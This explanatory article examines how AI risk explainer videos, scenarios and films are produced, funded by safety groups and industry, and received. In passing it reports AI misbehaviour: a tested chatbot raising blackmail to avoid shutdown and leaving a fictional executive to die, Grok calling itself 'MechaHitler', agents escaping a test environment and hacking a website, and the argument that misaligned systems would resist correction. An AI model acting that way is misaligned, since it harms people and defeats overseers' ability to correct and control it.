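# How AI explainer videos, stories and commentary shape public and policy views of AI risk

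## What AI risk explainers are and how they could influence people

An AI risk explainer is a video, essay or podcast episode that presents the dangers of artificial intelligence to people outside the field. Researchers, YouTubers, journalists, advocacy groups and former employees of AI companies all make them. Explainers also include films and scenarios, which are detailed stories of one way the future could go, written to make a forecast concrete. Research on AI safety mostly appears in technical papers that few voters, officials or investors read, so what they know of it usually comes from someone else's account.

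The main kinds are these:

- Explainer channels publish videos on YouTube or TikTok, usually with a presenter or animation. Robert Miles AI Safety, Rational Animations, AI in Context and Species are among the best known.
- Podcasts carry long interviews with researchers and executives, as on *The Cognitive Revolution* or Dwarkesh Patel's show, and often only some of the episodes concern risk.
- Essays and newsletters are quick. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, replied the next day.
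- Written scenarios include *AI 2027*, from a group called the AI Futures Project, and the fictional story at the centre of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.
- Documentaries put a filmmaker between the experts and the audience. In *The AI Doc*, the director Daniel Roher is about to become a father and goes from one expert to the next asking how worried to be.
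- Feature films supply images that nearly everyone already has. Coxon reached for one on national television, where he said that AI development "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'", as CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough* (2026) reported.

Sceptics use the same forms. The linguist Emily Bender gave interviews for both *The AI Doc* and *Ghost in the Machine*, a critical history of the technology, and the two films premiered at the same Sundance festival. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) praised *Ghost in the Machine* and dismissed *The AI Doc* as "hype of the doomer-booster variety". Doomers expect catastrophe from AI and boosters expect abundance.

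### What the material claims

One of three recurring claims is loss of control, the idea that AI systems will become able to act against human wishes and that people will be unable to stop them. Miles's channel covers the technical argument for this claim, and Podcast Addict's *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles* (2024) lists the argument's main parts. The orthogonality thesis holds that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, so intelligence alone does not ensure good intentions. Inner misalignment means that training can leave a system with a different goal from the one its developers intended. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Together, these ideas suggest that a capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to resist correction,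 and might succeed if it were far more capable than the people correcting it.

The strongest conclusion people draw from this is that AI poses an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", Coxon wrote in a post that Axios reproduced in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance above 10% within a decade. But in April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity.

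Misuse is a different worry, in which the system does what its user wants but the user wants something harmful, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons. Job loss can happen just because an employer finds the software cheaper than workers, without a rebellious machine or a malicious user. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, covers AI mainly through work and jobs.

A single piece often covers several kinds of AI risk. According to 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*, the story in *AI 2027* includes AI agents, job loss, AI systems that speed up AI research, security crackdowns and misalignment, and ends in a choice between slowing down and racing ahead. A viewer may therefore come away worried about wages and not about extinction, and answers to a survey question about "concern over AI" will not show which.

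### From niche channels to a mass audience

AI risk explainers were a small genre for years. In an early example, released on 16 June 2017, Miles explained a research paper in a nine-minute video for the YouTube channel Computerphile (TheTVDB, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety (Paper)*, 2020). He was by then building his own channel. *AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles* (Byford and Miles, 2021), a podcast conversation recorded in January 2021, has 349 plays and downloads on the podcast's website. By March 2024, Miles had the most popular series on the subject, with 145,000 subscribers and about 600,000 views for his top video.

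That audience was small but unusually close to the field. *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* reports that one author asked about fifty people, in varying words, which AI safety creators they watched or liked best. Everyone named Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Those asked were mostly insiders, so their answers are some evidence about recruitment but very little about the public.

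Rational Animations started in February 2021 with two people and a broader focus than AI safety. In the post *Introducing Rational Animations*, the channel's scriptwriter, who uses the pseudonym Writer, promised videos on clear thinking and on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Early subjects included Bitcoin and the planning fallacy. Four years later, the channel's description mentioned a team of about 40 and a particular focus on AI safety, according to vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats* (2025).

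The audience for AI risk videos jumped in 2025. The careers charity 80,000 Hours launched AI in Context with a film about *AI 2027*, hoping for 15,000 to 50,000 views, and got millions. A Species video reached 8 million views in three weeks, according to *Should other EA cause areas try to copy the recent success*. General science and education channels then began covering AI risk. SciShow ran a sponsored episode, and Crash Course's *Futures of AI* included one episode on the alignment problem and another on governance. By December 2025, the list in *What's going on in video in AI safety these days* (2025) included TikTok accounts, documentary makers and several French channels.

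In 2026, films about AI risk reached cinemas and then streaming services. *The AI Doc* premiered in January and was on Netflix by mid-September, according to Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026). Nick Holt showed *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* at the Tribeca festival in June. Weitzman (2026), in *'AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About' Review*, found the film both enlightening and anxiety-provoking. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Coxon's post of 8 September passed 150 million views in two days.

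Some of this growth was deliberate. The Inquirer reported that donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that the move to social video was a change of strategy. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, had concluded that the field now had plenty of findings on how AI can evade control but too few people to explain them.

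### From research to decision

If explainers affect what governments and companies do, they do so through several steps. A researcher publishes a finding. A scriptwriter turns it into a story, and a platform decides whom to show it to. Some viewers change their minds or start paying attention to the issue. Some of these viewers, or the people they talk to, are opinion leaders, such as journalists, celebrities or friends who know about computers. Eventually someone with authority makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.

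Drew Spartz, who runs Species, has described how he retitled a video after it flopped. The video was about a test at Anthropic where a chatbot, facing a shutdown, raised blackmail as a way to prevent it. Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to 10 million views. When a video does poorly on a platform, its maker can go back to the research for a detail that will draw more viewers, so what the public hears about an experiment may depend on which detail the maker chooses.

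A scenario can also reach policymakers before a video brings it to a mass audience. When 80,000 Hours introduced its film on *AI 2027*, it noted that the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat had interviewed the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, and that Vice President JD Vance said he had read the report. Both happened before the film came out, so the film and its millions of viewers played no part in any influence the scenario had on Vance.

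### Terms from communication research

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing an issue as selecting some of its features and making them prominent, in a way that favours one account of the problem, its cause, the moral judgment it deserves or the remedy. Tristan Harris, who appears in *The AI Doc*, gave an example when he described AI development as having the logic of an "arms race" (Democracy Now!, *The AI Doc*, 2026). This frame presents the problem as competition between companies and countries, which makes an agreement between rivals the natural remedy. It leaves out the question of whether the technology is as powerful as the competitors believe, and Entman stresses that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes.

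Entman illustrates the power of framing with an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. 72% chose the first programme over a gamble when it was described as saving 200 people, compared with 22% when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying. Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience, because people bring their own ideas to it. This caution applies to every content analysis of AI videos.

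A metaphor describes AI as if it were something else. The idea behind *New video from Palisade Research*, for example, was to explain that developers grow AI systems rather than program them. An analogy uses a similarity between AI and something else to support a claim. The YouTuber CGP Grey has compared AI to biological weapons because "Nuclear bombs don't walk out of factories on their own, pathogens do."

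Salience is how important people rank an issue against others, as distinct from what they think about it. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. Someone can believe that AI might end humanity and still care more about the rent. (Entman uses the word for the prominence of a piece of information in a text or to its reader, which is related but narrower.)

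Agenda setting is the idea that media affect which issues people think about, even when they do not change anyone's opinion. A month of videos on rogue AI might not change viewers' opinions of AI but still move it up the list of issues they want the government to deal with. The classic evidence is *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, a study of the 1968 US presidential campaign. McCombs and Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most to them, and coded the newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that served the town. The correlation between the emphasis in major news items and the voters' priorities was 0.967. That is very high, but it compares groups rather than individuals, over a handful of issues, and McCombs and Shaw said it did not prove the effect. Editors may follow their readers' concerns, and the Vietnam War could have driven both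 news coverage and voters' priorities in 1968. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe how later work extended the idea to which attributes of an issue get attention, which brought it closer to framing.

In the two-step flow, which Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues proposed in the 1940s, ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders, who pass them on with their own interpretation. Coxon's warning spread this way when the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously, and when an arts reporter in a group chat with Emily Forlini, who covers AI for *Fortune*, asked her what to make of "the impending AI apocalypse". Opinion leaders need not agree with what they pass on. The science presenter Hank Green told his followers to watch an AI in Context film twice, so that YouTube would show it to everyone, yet he leans towards thinking the idea that AI would kill us is silly.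 The effect of opinion leaders is also hard to see. Many commenters said they had subscribed because of Green, but the film's makers could find no obvious bump in its views.

Research links absorption in a story, known as narrative transportation, to accepting the beliefs the story implies. The channel AI in Context aims for something like this. In *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context*, the channel's makers credited part of their first film's success to its being a story, which people feel compelled to keep watching. But the average viewer left after 29% of the film, and even those who finished it may have enjoyed the story without believing it.

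### Views, opinions and policy

Video views, changed opinions and changed policy are separate outcomes, and evidence for one does not establish the next. Platforms' view counts show that a video reached screens, and watch-time data shows roughly how long people watched.

To show that a video changed opinions, researchers need to compare its viewers with similar people who did not see it. The cleanest way is a survey experiment, in which they randomly assign people to see different material and then compare their answers. Comments and likes don't provide this comparison. Likes made up 97.3% of the likes and dislikes on the AI in Context film about *AI 2027*, but they came from people who chose to watch and react, many of whom may already have been worried. A commenter from an animal charity evaluator told the film's makers that large audiences did "not equal changing the path we're on". The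 makers agreed and replied that "we don't know how much impact we're having".

Opponents of the safety movement face the same difficulty. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI. He too is claiming that people's opinions were changed, which can't be established from the size of the movement's budgets or the popularity of its videos.

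Experiments on policy influence are rarely possible, so researchers usually use process tracing, which tests a claimed cause in a single case by checking each link between it and the outcome. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a British MP had proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. But when Jan Leike posted a very similar warning on leaving OpenAI in 2024, it drew 6.1 million views and far less political response. The difference may partly reflect other events, since by September 2026 most Americans had turned against new data centres, and OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a test environment and hacked another company's website. Lichtenberg also raises the possibility of an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem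 more plausible because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the post's 150 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right or that viewers agreed with him.

Senator Bernie Sanders's reaction is even harder to attribute to the post. He was working on a bill to pause AI development, but he had already appeared with Ladish in a viral video about superhuman AI months before Coxon resigned.

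## How AI risk videos are made and who pays for them

80,000 Hours has published the costs, schedules and audience figures for the first two films on the channel AI in Context, which show how an AI risk video is made. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) covers *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, which retells the *AI 2027* scenario, and *If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one*. The second film is about Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts in July 2025.

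### How 80,000 Hours made its *AI 2027* film

80,000 Hours starts work on a film with a running document of dozens of possible topics. The team looks for "stories we can attach important technical points to, rather than pure explainers", and sketches a title, an opening and the main scenes for the best candidates before it picks one. *AI 2027* needed almost none of this work because it already had a plot, a fictional AI company and a year in its name. Other videos about the scenario also did well. The BBC World Service's was unusually successful, and one by the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan did 8.1 times as well as her average. Some of the audience for the 80,000 Hours film therefore probably came for the scenario and would have watched a plainer version.

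Outlining and scripting took three to four weeks. Writing is the main limit on how many films the team can make, since a script needs solid research, a strong opening and a storyline with room for technical asides. Colleagues, outside volunteers and technical advisers comment on the drafts. The team kept writing until the last minute on both films, and had to reshoot some scenes and record extra voiceover.

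The shoot lasted about three days, in a rented studio with a professional crew and cinema cameras. The presenter, Aric Floyd, is a former actor, and Phoebe Brooks, who produced and edited the film, has a background in film. The team had planned something closer to the explainers of the news site Vox, and the cinematic look was partly a lucky accident. Editing took another four and a half weeks. A single round of feedback could bring more than 200 comments, from complaints that a cut felt fast to suggestions that the team reshoot a whole section. Technical advisers signed off before launch, and 80,000 Hours announced the film in a newsletter that goes to 500,000 people.

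| | *AI 2027* film | "MechaHitler" film |
|---|---|---|
| Production time | about 9 weeks | about 11 weeks |
| Staff time | about 450 hours | about 450 hours (assumed) |
| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
| Total cost, with staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the film watched | 29% | 35% |
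| Likes | 363,413 | 156,203 |
| Comments | 35,000 | 14,500 |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |

Staff time makes up more than two thirds of the first film's cost, and the total implies a value of about $240 per hour of work. Messinger assumed that the second film took the same number of hours, without asking colleagues again. The second film cost more mainly because crews, studios and travel in the San Francisco Bay Area were expensive, and because the team spent more on props.

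When Messinger collected the figures, the first film had been out three months longer than the second, though both were by then getting far fewer views than at launch. 80,000 Hours reported in early 2026 that the first had 10 million views and the second 3 million. Dividing hours watched by views gives a little over nine minutes per view for each film. The first cost about 11 cents per hour watched and the second about 40 cents, but these figures don't measure the value of an hour of watching, which is much harder to estimate.

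### What happens to the argument

The channel's critics and makers largely agree that its focus on stories left too little room for argument. Matt Reardon criticised the *AI 2027* film for not making an argument, and thought the second film did better. Looking back on both, the team felt it had not stated its central message directly. For its third film, in early 2026, it wanted to present at least one complete argument for existential risk from loss of control, and it chose the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the basis.

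Floyd interviewed the book's co-author Nate Soares for five hours. He also spoke to Congressman Bill Foster, former Trump AI adviser Dean Ball and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who hold a range of views on the book. 80,000 Hours said the film would cover where its makers disagreed with the authors. The team still framed the film around the book's central fictional scenario. The fuller argument may have lost some viewers, as one commenter wondered whether the film was too technical for a general audience. The story also left gaps in the reasoning, and another commenter could not work out from the film why Sable, the AI in the story, acted as it did.

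A story adds feeling. Chana and Aric introduced the channel in a launch announcement, and a viewer who had already read *AI 2027* commented there, "I didn't get as emotional then as when I watched this." That is one person's reaction, but it is the one the makers wanted. They list the emotional weight of the ending among the reasons for the film's success, and they sometimes reshoot a scene just to strengthen a climax. Another early viewer felt dread and a sense that nothing could be done, and asked 80,000 Hours to include practical steps in later videos. The team tried to make those steps clearer in the third film.

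Uncertainty is also hard to convey in a story. *AI 2027* describes one of many paths its authors thought possible, but viewers of the film see only that one unfold. Some commenters called the film too speculative. A reader of the retrospective objected that it lacked caveats that any discussion of the scenario should emphasise.

Where a caveat comes in a film matters too. If the average view covered 29% of the film, fewer than 29% of views must have covered all of it, because the people who left early also watched something. Only a minority of the audience can have seen the emotional ending or any caveat in the closing minutes.

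The second film had stronger evidence behind it because it covered Grok's public posts rather than imagined events. AI in Context hoped it would teach viewers to watch trends in AI, look at the industry as a whole and think about companies' incentives. Some commenters found it too hard on Musk, or "woke". Others found it too soft and disputed the idea that nobody at xAI had intended the behaviour. Messinger counted this mix of complaints in the film's favour, though it doesn't show that the film was accurate. The film was shared less than the first one. Links from outside YouTube brought 1.1% of its traffic, compared with 4% for *AI 2027*.

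### Titles, thumbnails and "murder"

80,000 Hours keeps changing a video's title and thumbnail, the still picture that advertises it, after launch. The team makes dozens of thumbnails for each video, most of them after release. YouTube lets a channel show different versions to different viewers and compare the results. Each test runs for about six hours because the results at three hours often change, and someone checks them almost continuously for the first few days. The team drops a version that is clearly failing without waiting for statistical significance. It does not predict winners very well beforehand. At least two of its three winning thumbnails were made after launch, and a trial with paid advertisements did not predict the results well. Large text and, surprisingly, graphs tend to work.

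These tests select for whatever attracts viewers. They do not measure whether a title is accurate or what it leads people to believe if they read it without clicking, and far more people see a title than click on it.

Drew Spartz's switch from "blackmail" to "murder" had a basis in Anthropic's research. The June 2025 paper was mainly about blackmail in a simulated company, but the researchers also built a more contrived simulation in which a model could leave a fictional executive to die, and many of the models they tested did so. No real person was in danger, and Anthropic reported no sign of such behaviour in real use. Spartz moved the least realistic test in the paper into the most prominent place in the video, and viewers cannot tell from the word "murder" that the victim was fictional.

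Spartz credits the new title for the video's success. He may well be right, but he compared the same video before and after the change, which is weaker evidence than testing both titles at once. At AI in Context, Messinger found that grabby words such as "dark reign" do not necessarily do better. Many creators avoid words like "kill" because they believe YouTube shows such videos to fewer people. 80,000 Hours has mixed evidence on this. The "MechaHitler" film did not appear on YouTube's "hype" leaderboard despite having enough votes, but it still got millions of views.

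Spartz has since moved from news about AI companies to narrative videos, including some on different ways superhuman AI could take over. He told an audience of creators in Berkeley that telling stories about AI disaster evokes "the most primal caveman emotion", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, on the same panel, said that terms such as "recursive self-improvement" mean nothing to people in bars and airports, whereas "I think we might all die" makes them ask for more. The plainer sentence is easier to understand, but it leaves out the process the technical term describes, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

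### Money from AI safety groups

80,000 Hours makes its own films. Other safety groups pay people who already have an audience. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, does this because those videos get far more views than its own. By April 2026, all the 2025 and 2026 videos on its YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in total, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A single paid collaboration with a YouTuber had reached 1.6 million views, and an episode of SciShow that it sponsored had reached 1.8 million. In its report on 2025, ControlAI counts 14 videos with creators who together have more than 20 million subscribers, though that total doesn't show how many people watched the videos.

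The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, runs a grant programme for creators. It had funded 30 projects by April 2026, and its application form mentioned plans to spend $100,000 a month. According to the institute's *Digital Media Accelerator*, the programme will consider YouTube series, daily TikTok news, newsletters and podcasts. It prefers creators who already have a following and would cover AI safety repeatedly in their regular work. In September 2026 it began giving priority to work on the industry's "race-to-replace", harms and incidents from advanced systems, and loss of control.

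The Frame Fellowship supports the creators themselves. *The Frame Fellowship*, an advertisement for the first round, offered flights, housing, meals, a stipend and production resources for eight weeks in San Francisco. In *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety*, Singh (2026) describes founding the programme with Austin Chen after reading *AI 2027* and turning down a job in technology consulting. They chose 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants. Between January and March 2026, the fellows produced over 260 pieces of content with an estimated 7 million views, or about 27,000 per piece. The programme aimed to develop new communicators, and many of the fellows at least doubled their reach, though the average views per piece were far below those of a single SciShow episode.

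Fellows had to devote 60% of their content during the eight weeks to AI's impact on society, and videos about workplace automation counted as well as videos about catastrophe. According to Singh, 60% of fellows later received funding or contracts from organisations such as the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and the Seismic Foundation. One fellow, Mateus De Sousa, went from an average of 20,000 views per video to 200,000, was hired by Seismic to work on content strategy and got a year's funding from the Future of Life Institute. ControlAI was also a partner in the fellowship, according to Manifund. The same few organisations may therefore train, sponsor and employ a creator who wants to make a living from AI safety.

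The second round, which lasted ten weeks from September to November 2026, linked creators and safety groups more closely. Frame Fellowship announced 14 fellows and said several would work with particular organisations. One was to turn research into public content with the Center for AI Safety, and another was to help MATS, a training programme for researchers, attract more applicants. Singh had invited organisations to take on fellows who would "amplify your messages". A fellow in such a post does much the same job as a press officer, but viewers may still see them as an independent creator.

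Mox, one of the organisations that present Frame, advertised an earlier plan for a creators' fellowship as "an opportunity for attention arbitrage". It estimated that a dollar spent on AI safety videos buys about 120 viewer-minutes, where a viewer-minute is one person watching for one minute.

### Money from the AI industry

The industry's main political network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), its leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, said they were responding to "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment". They argued that this force would keep American workers from benefiting and create a patchwork of regulation, and called their network "the counterforce". Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the industry, puts Brockman's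 donation at $25 million.

The network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, has paid for influencer posts. The journalist Taylor Lorenz learned of the campaign when SM4, the marketing agency running it, invited her to take part. She reported in WIRED in May 2026 that agencies were offering creators deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, reprints parts of her article. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes two phases. In the first, lifestyle creators praised American AI while sharing family routines or organising tips. In the second, the campaign asked for direct warnings about China. Some creators declined because they disliked the focus on China or did not want to make their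 lifestyle videos political.

The first posts went mainly to left-leaning women interested in family life. A briefing document showed that Build American AI then wanted to add left-leaning political commentators, business and technology figures, and men who post about lifestyle. Uche Madson, who posts about motherhood, told 412,000 Instagram followers that investing in American AI was important for innovation and jobs.

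An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the company had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had "not provided funding or any other support to them". In June 2026 the company added that Brockman and his wife had acted in a personal capacity and that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI. But Obsolete reports that Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a journalist that month. OpenAI again denied funding the group. Brockman's funding is undisputed, but it remains unproven whether OpenAI itself directs or pays for the influencer campaign.

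A larger set of posts came to light in November 2026, when Philip Dowdell identified more than 80 influencers on X who had likely taken money to promote articles, most of which were favourable to the AI industry. He reported this in Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* The posts went back more than a year, and the latest campaign ended on 10 November. Dowdell found them through their shortened links, which sent readers through a tracking address before the article. Several clues tie that address to Urban Legend, a marketing company whose 2023 terms promised creators a fee for actions such as clicks and sign-ups. Urban Legend declined to comment.

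The links are good evidence that one company organised the posts, but they do not show who paid it. Only one post was marked as an advertisement and also mentioned Build American AI. Urban Legend also runs campaigns for many clients on other subjects, and most of the roughly 8,000 posts that Dowdell traced were unrelated to AI.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) also has a New Media Fellowship, which brought together 65 people from technology and media in early 2026 and a second group that April. The fellowship is not about AI risk, but like Frame, it offers mentors and contacts to people who are good at online media and helps them get to know each other.

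### Who tells the audience about the money

The safety groups' stated rules on disclosure are stricter. The Future of Life Institute requires every creator it funds to disclose its support in a way that suits the platform. Rational Animations thanked ControlAI at the end of a video they made together. Madson and another influencer, Megan Linke, labelled their posts for Build American AI as advertisements but did not name the advertiser. Most of the posts Dowdell traced had no label.

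Some creators may not follow a rule, however, and a label works better for a sponsored video than for a fellowship. A programme that pays for a creator's housing for eight weeks supports every video they make in that time, including those without a sponsor. Scrutiny of the funding has also been one-sided. The Midas Project, the industry watchdog that publishes Model Republic, was to host one of Frame's autumn fellows, an investigative journalist, to make videos about the accountability of AI companies. Its findings about Urban Legend rest on links that anyone can check, but a comparison would be fairer if someone traced the safety groups' payments as persistently.

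Hidden payment is common in political content. In October 2026, NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) reported a sting in which 35% of TikTok influencers agreed to promote midterm candidates without disclosing that they were paid. *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) describes an opaque trade in which posts that look like grassroots opinion are often paid for. Its examples include influencers who did not disclose in their posts that the billionaire Tom Steyer's campaign for governor of California had paid them. The state's regulator investigated and closed the case without fines. Build American AI's agency seems to have followed the trade's usual practices, which makes its lack of openness less unusual.

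### Who writes the words

Sponsors on both sides have supplied words as well as money. Rational Animations said in a post on an effective altruism forum that its writer Arthur Frost wrote the script for the ControlAI video with Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI. According to the post, they adapted it from *The Compendium*, a text on extinction risk, and ControlAI gave several rounds of extensive feedback. The channel says in the video's closing thanks that ControlAI's support made the explainer possible, but not that Miotti helped write it. It adds that the subject has always been important to the channel, and its earlier videos support this.

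Build American AI gave creators sample lines to say in the first person. In one, the speaker has "just learned" that China is trying hard to beat the United States in AI, worries that China could get personal data from "me and my kids", and ends, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" This goes further than ControlAI's part in the animated script, because Rational Animations was arguing for something it had long believed and made videos about. A parent reading the sample lines may never have thought about Chinese AI, and would be presenting a client's message as a personal discovery.

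The Frame Fellowship's content rule is the least restrictive of these controls because it sets the subject but not the opinion. The Future of Life Institute's priorities steer creators more, because grant topics such as the "race-to-replace" and "how we can pivot towards a more pro-human path" include a view of what is wrong and what should happen.

It is less clear who did what on the SciShow episode. In fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), a critic argued that the usual idea of a sponsor did not fit, because the whole video was the advertisement and it sent viewers to ControlAI at the end. He noticed that Hank Green read out a well-known statement on AI risk almost word for word but left out its key word, "extinction", which ControlAI's own page used three times. The critic suspected that the aim was to worry viewers enough to click through but not enough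 to ask questions.

He had no evidence of that motive, or of who had cut the word. He was also wrong to dispute the episode's claim that Nobel Prize winners had signed the statement, since Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, who both signed it, won Nobel Prizes in 2024. Still, the omission made a warning about human extinction sound milder for an audience that had come for general science, whereas Spartz's title made a research finding sound more deadly to win an audience.

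Green defended the sponsorship by pointing to his work as a whole. In an April 2026 statement, he said he wants to give viewers a better understanding of AI by exposing them to different views, and he mentioned unsponsored interviews with critics of AI companies' hype, with Senator Bernie Sanders and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This reasonably answers the charge that ControlAI bought his opinion, especially as he told the same reporters that he did not share its fears. But the other views are on his personal channel, so people who watch only the sponsored episode miss them.

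Green offers sponsors mostly his viewers' trust, which suffered for a different reason in August 2026. Rogelberg (2026) reported that he had apologised for his use of AI after fans accused him of producing videos with it, and that he planned to make less content. AI had not written the line that first made viewers suspicious, according to Scientific American, but Green was concerned about how heavily he had come to rely on it earlier in his work. Messinger also used language models to draft parts of the AI in Context retrospective, and some viewers guessed that Floyd was AI-generated because he seemed too perfect.

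### What the two sides want people to fear

ControlAI's video with Rational Animations presents AI itself as the danger. The script projects rising AI capability forward to systems that could wipe out humanity through indifference, then includes a call for viewers to join ControlAI's campaign. The narrator admits that nobody is sure when this would happen and that the future could go other ways, but calls extinction "the default path". Other videos that received money from safety groups are much milder and cover how researchers measure AI progress or how existing systems misbehave.

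Build American AI's campaign presents China as the danger and more American AI as the protection. It uses the metaphor of a race, in which slowing down means losing. Supporters of the message argue that the competition is real and that the United States must invest heavily for the sake of its economy and national security. This is a serious position, and many people hold it without being paid to. But the sample script leaves out the national argument almost entirely and focuses on a family's data and jobs.

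The industry's messages also vary. The articles that Urban Legend's influencers promoted included attacks on both Anthropic and OpenAI for being "woke". They also included defences of selling Nvidia's advanced chips to China, a position that is hard to reconcile with a campaign to make Americans fear Chinese AI. Only three of the articles in the about two dozen AI campaigns were cautious about AI.

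It may not be obvious which side a post comes from. Obsolete reports that Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project connected Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be enemies, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". "John Doomer" predicted an AI apocalypse within a year and posted an image of an assault rifle. If the connection is right, alarming posts that looked like AI safety advocacy came from an account linked to the safety movement's opponents. Anyone who studies what the public hears from AI safety advocates would need to check who runs an account before counting its posts.

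Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, told the reporters who covered the Berkeley event that spending by both camps had polarised the field. She said policymakers now treat AI safety as something to embrace or resist, at a time when the technology's effects on civil rights need more attention.

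## How many people the videos reach and how their reach is valued

Ten million views is a lot for a film about AI risk, but most of what people watch about AI isn't about its dangers. *Memes > Doom*, from the newsletter Free Systems, gives a rough picture of the mix, based on about 25,000 videos about AI posted on YouTube and TikTok in 2026. The videos came from influencers, jokers, news channels and educators, and had more than 2 billion views in total.

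### What people see about AI on YouTube and TikTok

The researchers searched for keywords that suggest a positive or negative attitude to AI. They transcribed the videos with the speech recognition program Whisper and had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, classify them. The models first filtered out irrelevant videos and judged the stance of the rest. The models then checked these judgments under stricter rules, dropping doubtful videos rather than risking misclassifying them. Finally, they assigned each video a topic from a fixed list. The researchers audited samples by hand to decide how confident the models had to be. They weighted each topic by views, so one video with a million views counts as much as a thousand videos with a thousand views each.

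Content that adopts AI led content that resists it by about 3 to 1. Adopting AI can mean making jokes with it or using it to find a job, and doesn't require an opinion about the technology's future.

| Content that adopts AI | Share | Content that resists AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memes and effects | 43% | Creative theft | 22% |
| Careers and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
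| Creative tools | 15% | Job displacement | 13% |
| Education and learning | 8% | General dislike of AI | 13% |
| AI companions | 4% | Existential risk | 8% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | Energy and data centres | 6% |

Resisting content makes up about a quarter of the total, and existential risk accounts for 8% of that quarter, so it makes up about 2% of the reach studied, or roughly 40 million of the 2 billion views. This assumes that the 3-to-1 ratio holds for views, although Free Systems describes it as a ratio of videos.

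Explainers are only part of this 2%. Many of the most popular videos are clips of famous people such as Geoffrey Hinton giving their opinions, or summaries of those opinions. One viral TikTok was about Anthropic's Mythos model getting into the wrong hands, a fear of misuse rather than of losing control. Another contained a warning that AI can be "very demonic".

AI risk in a wider sense gets more attention. Deepfakes, job losses and existential risk together make up 40% of the resisting content, or about 10% of the total. In videos on job losses, creators often describe how AI took a particular person's work and blame someone by name, such as Mark Zuckerberg. On TikTok they often talk about manual and service jobs rather than the office jobs that AI companies warn about. A quarter of the adopting content is about using AI to get ahead, so someone worried about work may see AI presented as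 both the threat and the remedy in the same feed.

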